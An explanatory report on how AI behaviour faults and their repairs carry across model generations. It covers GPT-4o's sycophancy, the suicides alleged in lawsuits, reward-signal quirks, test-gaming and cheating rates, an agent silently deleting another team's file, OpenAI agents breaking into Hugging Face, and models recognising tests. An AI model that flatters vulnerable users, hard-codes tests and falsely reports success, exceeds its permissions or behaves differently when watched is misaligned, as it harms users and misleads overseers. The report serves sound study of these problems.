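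The researchers queried these models through the API with their own system prompt, so people who use ChatGPT may get different answers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested for such differences using posts by people who asked an internet forum whether they had behaved badly. When the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, a grader checked whether the model validated them, avoided being direct or accepted their framing of the problem. The study also compared a model's answers to two opposing versions of the same dispute. Results differed between chat apps and the default API. An outside test through the API might therefore miss a fault that OpenAI introduced or repaired in ChatGPT itself.

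### The other promises

OpenAI made several further commitments in its two accounts. Published evidence suggests it kept some of them, but others depend on decisions that only the company can see.

| Promise | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Improve offline and A/B tests | Kept: live measurement of sycophancy for GPT-5, and simulated long conversations for later models |
| Explain the known limitations of updates | Kept for the August 2026 default models |
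| Offer a choice of personalities | Kept by November 2025 |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | Partly visible: new blocking tests for GPT-6 Astra, concerned with alignment |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Not visible from outside |
| Run an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | Hard to check, because OpenAI did not say which cases |
| Give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction | OpenAI stated the aim without publishing a method |

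The research on emotional reliance was still separate from the launch process in May 2025, but later became part of it. In October, OpenAI announced that it had created a new set of tests for emotional reliance, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records. The system cards of August and September 2026 still covered emotional reliance, by then using newer tests with simulated users. This is stronger evidence of a lasting lesson than the original promise, because new models now face a kind of launch test that did not exist when OpenAI released HH.

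The blocking tests for Astra are less clearly a result of the April incident. OpenAI introduced them as part of the safeguards that followed the break-in at Hugging Face, before letting its own staff use the model widely. They check whether a model respects its limits, which has little to do with whether it flatters people.

OpenAI did not promise to stop training on what users like. The GPT-5 system card says the company continuously trains ChatGPT's router, which chooses the model that answers each question, partly on how often users prefer its responses. This is less risky than rewarding a model for each pleasing sentence, because the router only chooses among existing models. But if users prefer the more flattering of two models, the router could learn to send them to that one.

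OpenAI's most important promise was that staff who sensed something wrong could stop a launch even if the metrics looked good. Outsiders could verify this only if OpenAI disclosed a case where staff had done so.

### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on August 7, 2025, and many users were unhappy. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human". Within days, Altman announced that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back. He later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

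OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and planned to make GPT-5 warmer, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. It hoped to make the new personality less polarising than GPT-4o's. People can want a friendlier chatbot without wanting one that agrees with everything they say, but a company will find these wishes hard to separate in user feedback, because someone used to constant agreement may well describe its absence as coldness.

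OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it in the API. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day by then. More people may have liked the model than chose it, because free users had lost access and subscribers had to select it themselves. Because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every day, 0.1% could also be several hundred thousand people.

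OpenAI had a less sycophantic model in August 2025 but kept selling access to the more sycophantic GPT-4o for another six months. Users who needed continuity had a reasonable case for keeping it, and a sudden withdrawal might have upset people who depended on the model. But the people most attached to GPT-4o probably included some of those most at risk from its constant validation.

### Allegations and findings of harm

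The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died. These cases do not show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how common such crises are among ChatGPT's users.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died on April 11. The *Times* reports that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but also discouraged Raine from telling his family and in its final messages gave practical help with a method. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the case will bring chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the HH update, so withdrawing it sooner could not have helped him.

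In November 2025, lawyers for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, filed seven more lawsuits. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, an entry in the Japanese incident log 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう that cites the Associated Press. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. The claims concern GPT-4o as a whole, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024.

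More suits followed in 2026, though not all concern GPT-4o. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes another suit, by parents who say their daughter died after tapering off her medicine with ChatGPT's help. EconoTimes notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

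Plaintiffs would generally need to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm to win such cases, which is difficult with suicide because it usually has several causes. But OpenAI does not need that much proof to change a model. It described the April update itself as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which was enough to show that the model was behaving dangerously.

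### The problem that took months to recognise

OpenAI had several warnings before HH. In 2020, its staff saw people become dependent on Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at the company, tested the underlying model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some harm to users had been foreseen.

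In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but it gave OpenAI good reason to watch this group.

In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar". The emails came a month before HH and were the sort of unprompted user report that iterative deployment relies on.

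But OpenAI could not see how widespread the problem was. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The users in trouble were also much less likely than HH's critics to report a fault, and the emails that reached Altman were about how incredible the conversations were.

OpenAI introduced remedies over the following months. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. An update on October 3, made with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). After GPT-5's release, the company estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.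 With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These signs are not diagnoses, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition.

OpenAI took about three days to decide that HH was unacceptable, but it did not release a default model that dealt with much of the wider problem until five months after the March emails. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because editing a prompt is faster than training a model. Much of it arose because OpenAI was tracking whether people returned to ChatGPT, which could miss the problem because a person with a delusion may return many times a day.

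That measure remained important. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

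## How repairs and faults pass from one model to the next

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt, withdrawing the update and, some months later, training GPT-5 against sycophancy. Only the training affected how the next model behaved. The quickest repairs tend not to carry over to the next generation. Faults can pass to a new model even if the developer doesn't intend it.

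### Where a developer can make a repair

The times in this table are approximate and vary between companies.

| Place of repair | How fast it works | Does it change the model? | What must happen for it to affect the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product limit, such as a cap on conversation length | Hours to days | No | Staff impose the limit again, or use what they learned in training |
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | No | Staff copy the instruction across, and the new model follows it |
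| External classifier | Hours to adjust, weeks to build | No | Staff attach it to the new model and check that it still catches the fault |
| Post-training | Weeks to months | Yes | Developers reuse the corrected examples or reward signals |
| Training data | Months | Yes, once a model trains on it | Developers correct the data before the next run uses it |
| Test suite | Days to write, then works at each launch | No | Staff run the test, and a bad result leads to a repair or a delay |
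| Written specification of behaviour | Days to edit | Not by itself | Developers turn the new rule into examples, reward signals or tests |

Microsoft's turn limits on Bing are an example of a product limit.

A system prompt works only if the model follows it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. A prompt can therefore suppress the usual form of a fault without removing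 the underlying tendency.

An external classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. As a result, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5, which has the same weights without those safeguards, scored far higher. Anthropic can adjust this kind of repair without retraining the model. When it released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it temporarily set a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false alarms.

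Post-training changes the weights, so the repair reaches everyone who uses the updated model. But when developers pretrain a new model, they start with new weights and have to repeat the post-training. They can reuse only the example answers and reward signals they kept from the old repair. If they discarded these, or if the new model responds to them differently, the fault may return.

A test doesn't change the model, but it is probably the easiest repair to reuse, because developers can run it on any later model. The written specification is furthest from the model's actual behaviour. OpenAI's specification already had a rule against sycophancy when its model became sycophantic in April 2025. Companies also write these documents for the near future. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that OpenAI's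 specification is written for only the next zero to three months.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault that passed through several models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics in ChatGPT's answers, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

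A few months later, staff and users noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so they were about 78 times as common in a Nerdy response as in any other.

In the system prompt for this personality, OpenAI had asked for playful language, which partly explained the habit. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening it. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had unintentionally given higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

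OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%. Few users of the ordinary ChatGPT would notice such a change, even though the same reward caused it.

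OpenAI also reused its models' answers as training examples. An answer that mentioned a goblin and scored well could become an example for later training. Training on such examples made the model more likely to mention goblins, and some of those new answers could become examples too. OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

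Even a slight preference can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose a developer generates two answers to each prompt, keeps the higher-scoring one, and trains the model to reproduce the mix it kept. At first, 1% of answers contain a creature word. When only one answer in a pair has one, that answer scores higher 60% of the time. If p is the share of answers with creature words, the share among the kept answers is p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6. The share rises to about 1.2% after one round, 6% after ten and 29% after twenty. If the scoring favoured neither answer, it would stay at 1%. OpenAI has not published its real figures, and its training is more complicated than this.

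OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The new model never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction as forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

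Lessons from earlier models helped OpenAI's staff recognise the fault in GPT-5.5 but came too late to keep it out of the model's training. Removing the personality from the product did not mean the fault was gone, because the training examples still contained it.

The goblin fault was unusually easy for OpenAI to trace, because a computer can find every answer that contains "goblin" and compare its score with the scores of other answers. If a reward signal slightly favoured unjustified confidence, developers would have no single word to search for, and they would need a reliable way to recognise the fault before they could find its cause. The investigation gave OpenAI new tools for auditing behaviour, which may help with more serious faults. But OpenAI's account does not include a goblin count from a model trained entirely after the repairs, so it does not show how well the repairs worked.

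### Inheritance from text

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it had trained Claude Opus 5 partly on "synthetic data generated by other models", which it did not name. Forethought thinks nearly all current language models probably learn from some synthetic data. A common method is to have a model solve problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, and use it to train a later model. Developers choose this reasoning because it solves the problems, but it may also reflect the earlier model's habits.

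Filtering training data can fail to keep one model's bad habits from passing to the next. Forethought describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to be a "reward hacker", one that looks for ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. They kept only its reasoning from attempts where it did not cheat, removed the original instruction, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model still picked up the tendency to cheat. Forethought suggests that it learned this from passages where the first model considered cheating.

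Forethought also cites an experiment in which a model's answers passed on a positive attitude towards a particular target, even though the researchers had used other models to filter out answers that showed it. This happened even when the researchers told the filtering models which target to look for. OpenAI's creature words were much easier to filter out because the unwanted behaviour was the use of the words themselves.

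One explanation for such results is the persona selection model, according to which training a model to give a certain answer also teaches it to be the kind of character who would give that answer. If so, a new model trained on many of its predecessor's answers may come to resemble it in ways unrelated to the subject of those answers. This could preserve good behaviour as well as bad. A developer that had spent a year making a model honest would want its successor to inherit that honesty.

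The strength of the effect in real products is unclear. Forethought expects developers to overcome it with little trouble for narrow, easily noticed behaviours, by writing training examples that counter them. Broad attitudes and goals could be much harder to change.

Developers also train models on what people write about AI. Forethought cites experiments in which models trained on text about misaligned AIs behaved worse, apparently because they had learned that AIs behave this way. Post-training removed most of the effect but not all of it. Forethought infers that text naming "Claude" or "ChatGPT" might influence models more than text about AI in general, though it thinks post-training could greatly weaken this effect too.

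Iterative deployment depends partly on users and journalists publishing a model's failures. An awkward side effect is that a developer that collects text from the web may then train its next model on their reports. Developers could filter some of these reports out of the training text and keep them as tests.

### Habits of companies and users

Some behaviour persists because it is hard to change. Forethought points out that a company's specification is usually a compromise between many teams, including its lawyers and safety researchers, and that renegotiating it takes time. The company may have built its training methods around the document's general approach, and the people who wrote it may be attached to it.

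Experience from deployment can discourage change. After billions of conversations, a company knows fairly well where its current specification leads to bad behaviour, whereas a very different one could have faults that nobody has seen. Small revisions are therefore the cautious choice, even if someone starting from scratch would write something else. But a company that makes only small revisions may keep a rule that no longer suits its models.

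Users and businesses add to the pressure to keep a model's behavior in the next one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, many people wanted it back. Businesses that build products on a model come to depend on what it refuses to do, and they might have to add their own filters if a new model refused less.

Forethought recommends that companies prepare for major changes before they need them, for example by writing an alternative specification, creating training examples and tests for it, and trying it on a smaller internal model. It also recommends extra care when models gain a new ability, such as watching a user's room through a camera, because the first version's behaviour may set expectations for later ones.

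Faults can also spread between AI agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with automatic checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

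Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents from using it. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

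Vaid's experiments studied agents working together, not successive generations of models. But a company that replaces the model behind its agents may leave the agents' shared notes and code in place. If the new model reads those files, it could pick up the old model's cheats on its first day of use. To prevent this, the company would have to remove the cheats from its working files as well as its training data.

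### Test-gaming from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4

Some of the better evidence that repairs carry over comes from Anthropic's coding models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, sometimes passed programmers' tests by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers, rather than code that worked in general.

In one example, Anthropic asked models to write a function that calculates integrals, but deliberately put a wrong answer in one of the four tests, so no honest solution could pass them all. Sonnet 3.7 first wrote a correct function, then added code that returned the expected number for every test. Even when the user told it not to hard-code answers and to report faulty tests, it added a special case for the faulty test and said that all the tests had passed. Given the same instructions, its successor Claude Opus 4 told the user that the test was wrong.

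While training the Claude 4 models, which it released in May 2025, Anthropic improved its monitoring for cheating and trained human reviewers to recognise it. It also made the training tasks harder to cheat on and adjusted their instructions and reward signals. It built new tests from the faults it had seen in Sonnet 3.7 and ran them throughout training as an early warning.

| How Anthropic measured cheating | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
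|---|---|---|---|
| Selected coding problems, checked by a classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| The same problems, checked with hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks, without a warning | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with a warning not to cheat | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Anthropic reported an average decrease in hard-coding of 69% for Sonnet 4 and 67% for Opus 4. The largest improvement came from the warning in the prompt, which did nothing for Sonnet 3.7 but worked well on the new models. A repair in the prompt can therefore depend on an earlier repair in training.

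The averages probably make the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. Anthropic selected problems on which Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to cheat, so almost any other model would look better on them. As far as Anthropic's description shows, the impossible tasks did not have this bias. The cheating rate on those tasks without a warning fell by about a third, which is still a substantial improvement, but both new models cheated on about half of them.

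This case has most of what the imaginary example of the missed medicine dose lacked. But Anthropic made many changes at once, so outsiders cannot tell which of them helped. The case is also weak evidence that public release uncovers problems, because Anthropic had already noticed the habit in its own evaluations and described it when it launched Sonnet 3.7. Customers' experience may still have shown how much the habit mattered.

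### Later Claude models

Progress since then has been less clear. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding tasks without a warning and 20.0% with one. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%. According to the summary, no previous model had cheated less than Mythos Preview, yet Sonnet 4 cheated on 7% with a warning in 2025. Anthropic presumably changed the tasks or the warning in between, so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable.

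Other kinds of misbehaviour have gone up as well as down between releases. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had about the same low overall rate of misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.5, with increases in some kinds. In July 2026, Opus 5 did better than its predecessors in an automated audit of behaviour, but Anthropic found that the new model made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

Opus 5.5 followed two months later. In long test conversations, Anthropic found that it handled biological weapons topics better than its predecessor but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also agreed most often to help with legitimate security work. The two results may be related, because training a model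 to refuse fewer reasonable requests can make it refuse fewer harmful ones.

A repair made in one generation can weaken in the next while developers improve something else, so they need to keep running old tests after a model has passed them. Even then, they may have to choose between two models that each fix a different fault.

### Do lessons spread between companies?

Companies could also learn from each other's failures, but independent tests from December 2026 suggest that they either do so unevenly or differ a lot in how they use the lessons. Gray Swan, a security company, tested 20 models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results,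 including those for Claude, Grok and the open-weight models.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
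| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished the task without reporting this.

Some of the differences within companies look like progress. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so the Gemini comparison is between different types of model as well as different generations. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5's cheating rate.

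The differences between companies are more striking. Anthropic described its repairs for test-gaming in May 2025, a year and a half before Gray Swan published these results, yet Grok 4.7 still cheated in about half its runs. This suggests that knowing about the problem is not enough to close the gap. Anthropic explained its approach only in general terms, so another company could not copy its monitoring tools or reward signals from the description. A competitor might also have known what to do but given it a lower priority.

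Greater ability alone does not seem to remove the fault. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked tried to cheat in some cybersecurity tests. AISI found that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and concluded that training methods substantially influenced it. This makes it more plausible that deliberate repairs explain some of the low scores. AISI also noted that people had reported such cheating more than a year earlier, which suggested that it might be difficult to train away.

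Public scores may help lessons spread. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so developers can see roughly where their agents fail without seeing the test items. Companies could still learn to do well on this kind of test without making their agents more trustworthy elsewhere.

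Comparisons like these cannot show how much of the improvement came from deployment, because the companies also train their models differently, spend different amounts on internal testing, and can buy outside help, including private evaluations from Gray Swan. Google has an enormous number of users, but its models did not have the lowest scores. A model could also get a better score by hiding its cheating better. NIST, the US standards agency, cautioned that its counts of cheating showed what its detection tool had found, not how models behave in absolute terms.

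To measure the effect of deployment, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one on examples from real use and the other on an equal number from laboratory tests, then test both on failures absent from both models' training data. No company has published such a comparison for a leading model, and running one with a large model would be very expensive.

OpenAI's low scores illustrate the difficulty. In July 2026, Faisal reports, about 1,200 of its agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board they were not supposed to use, looking for ways to fool the scoring in a cybersecurity test. They broke into Hugging Face during the same test. The incident gave OpenAI a strong reason to train its next models not to cheat. If the incident helps explain GPT-6.2 Astra's score, OpenAI learned the lesson from an internal test, before any public release.

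## Testing a new model on the last model's conversations

Developers can reuse an old test on any later model, but they can only write tests for faults they have thought of. Deployment simulation partly avoids this limit. The developer has the new model answer conversations that people had with its last model, then looks at what goes wrong. This is the most direct published way of turning one model's use into a test of the next. OpenAI has reported results from it since GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and in June 2026 it published a study of how well the method works.

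### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. Sample. The team picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. Regenerate. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search for new faults. An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
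4. Estimate. For each known fault, a grader (another model with fixed instructions) counts the replies that show it.
5. Check. If the company releases the model, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the results with the forecast.

In the study, r(X → Y) is the share of replies with a given fault when model X answers conversations taken from model Y's users. The method uses it to forecast r(X), the share when X is actually in use. For example, when GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's conversations, r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) for breaking OpenAI's rules on hate was 25.1 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate after GPT-5.4's release was 39.0. GPT-5.2's own rate had been 17.9, so the forecast was right that the rate would rise but underestimated the increase.

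OpenAI's usual safety tests cannot directly produce such a number. Its "Challenging Prompts" are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. A model that fails 5% of them might fail one ordinary conversation in 1,000 or one in a million. The Challenging Prompts are still better for testing how a model behaves in rare and severe situations, which a random sample will mostly lack.

The random sample also has gaps. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore cover little of how companies use the model.

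### How good the forecasts were

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour: 11 are types of harmful content, and most of the rest are types of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background.

The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. GPT-5.4 was public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind.

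These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
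| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method, because lying about tools more than tripled between the two models and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be 15 or about 6.7.

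OpenAI's main result is that the simulation correctly forecast whether the rate of a type of harmful content would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These were the cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not forecast any change. Without those three cases, the simulation was correct in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten.

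A more practical problem with the 92% is that nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. A developer sees only the forecast and has to decide whether to believe it. Based on the rounded rates in the study's appendix, the simulation forecast a change of that size 12 times for these types of content. It had the direction right in ten cases, and in seven the real change was also that large. Such forecasts are useful, but a developer would be wrong to treat each one as a fact.

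The simulation also failed to beat the simple forecast that each fault would stay as common as it was in the last model. The team scored each forecast p against the K failures it later found in N replies, using −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N. A higher score is worse, and means the real count would be more surprising if the forecast were right. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Its large gain on tools and large loss on made-up facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

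The simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The developer presumably cares most about the 11 categories with larger changes, which it could not anticipate by assuming no change.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its inputs. With these corrected, its method beat Challenging Prompts at estimating GPT-5.4's rates in six of nine categories, down from eight. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, and doing so makes the favourable results easier to believe.

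Checking the forecasts has since proved difficult to keep up. OpenAI ran the simulation again before releasing GPT-5.5, using GPT-5.4's conversations. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company then changed the procedure too much to fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. It said it would prioritize such checks in future.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking. The harm to any one user was presumably small, but the model was misrepresenting its work, and this was the most common of the misaligned behaviours the study listed.

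In a retrospective test, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write new replies in GPT-5's old conversations. They report that the automated audit of these replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The old conversations exposed this fault even though GPT-5 had not shown it. This is good evidence for the method's central idea, because nobody had to think of the fault in advance.

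But it is a single case, and an easy one, because the fault was common. It was also the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during those months, so the audit could not be checked against any others. The team calls this limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

Three versions later, the method did badly on the same fault, calculator hacking. It forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The method had predicted a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

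To find the source of such errors, the team ran another simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own users. In a perfect simulation, r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4) would equal the real rate, so any gap between them must come from differences between the simulated product and the real one. The gap between r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4) and r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) measures the effect of using conversations from the older model's users.

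The simulated product caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies through different software from the kind ChatGPT used, a problem it has since fixed. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because it is easier for a company to fix its software than to predict what people will ask next year.

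In July 2026, OpenAI reported no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The behavior may be gone, but the last published forecast for it was far too low, so that result would be much more convincing alongside a count from real use.

### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness, and it can make any test a developer runs before release less reliable. Conversations from real users should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

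Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also looked for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
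|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The simulation looks almost the same as real use on all three. The figures of nearly 100% for traditional tests are less alarming than they seem, because some of those tests were competition maths problems and coding exercises with an obvious exam format. A model that recognises an exam won't necessarily cheat less. The results for alignment tests are more troubling, because good behaviour in these tests is supposed to be evidence of good behaviour in real use. In the tests for scheming, the reasoning contained metagaming 62% of the time.

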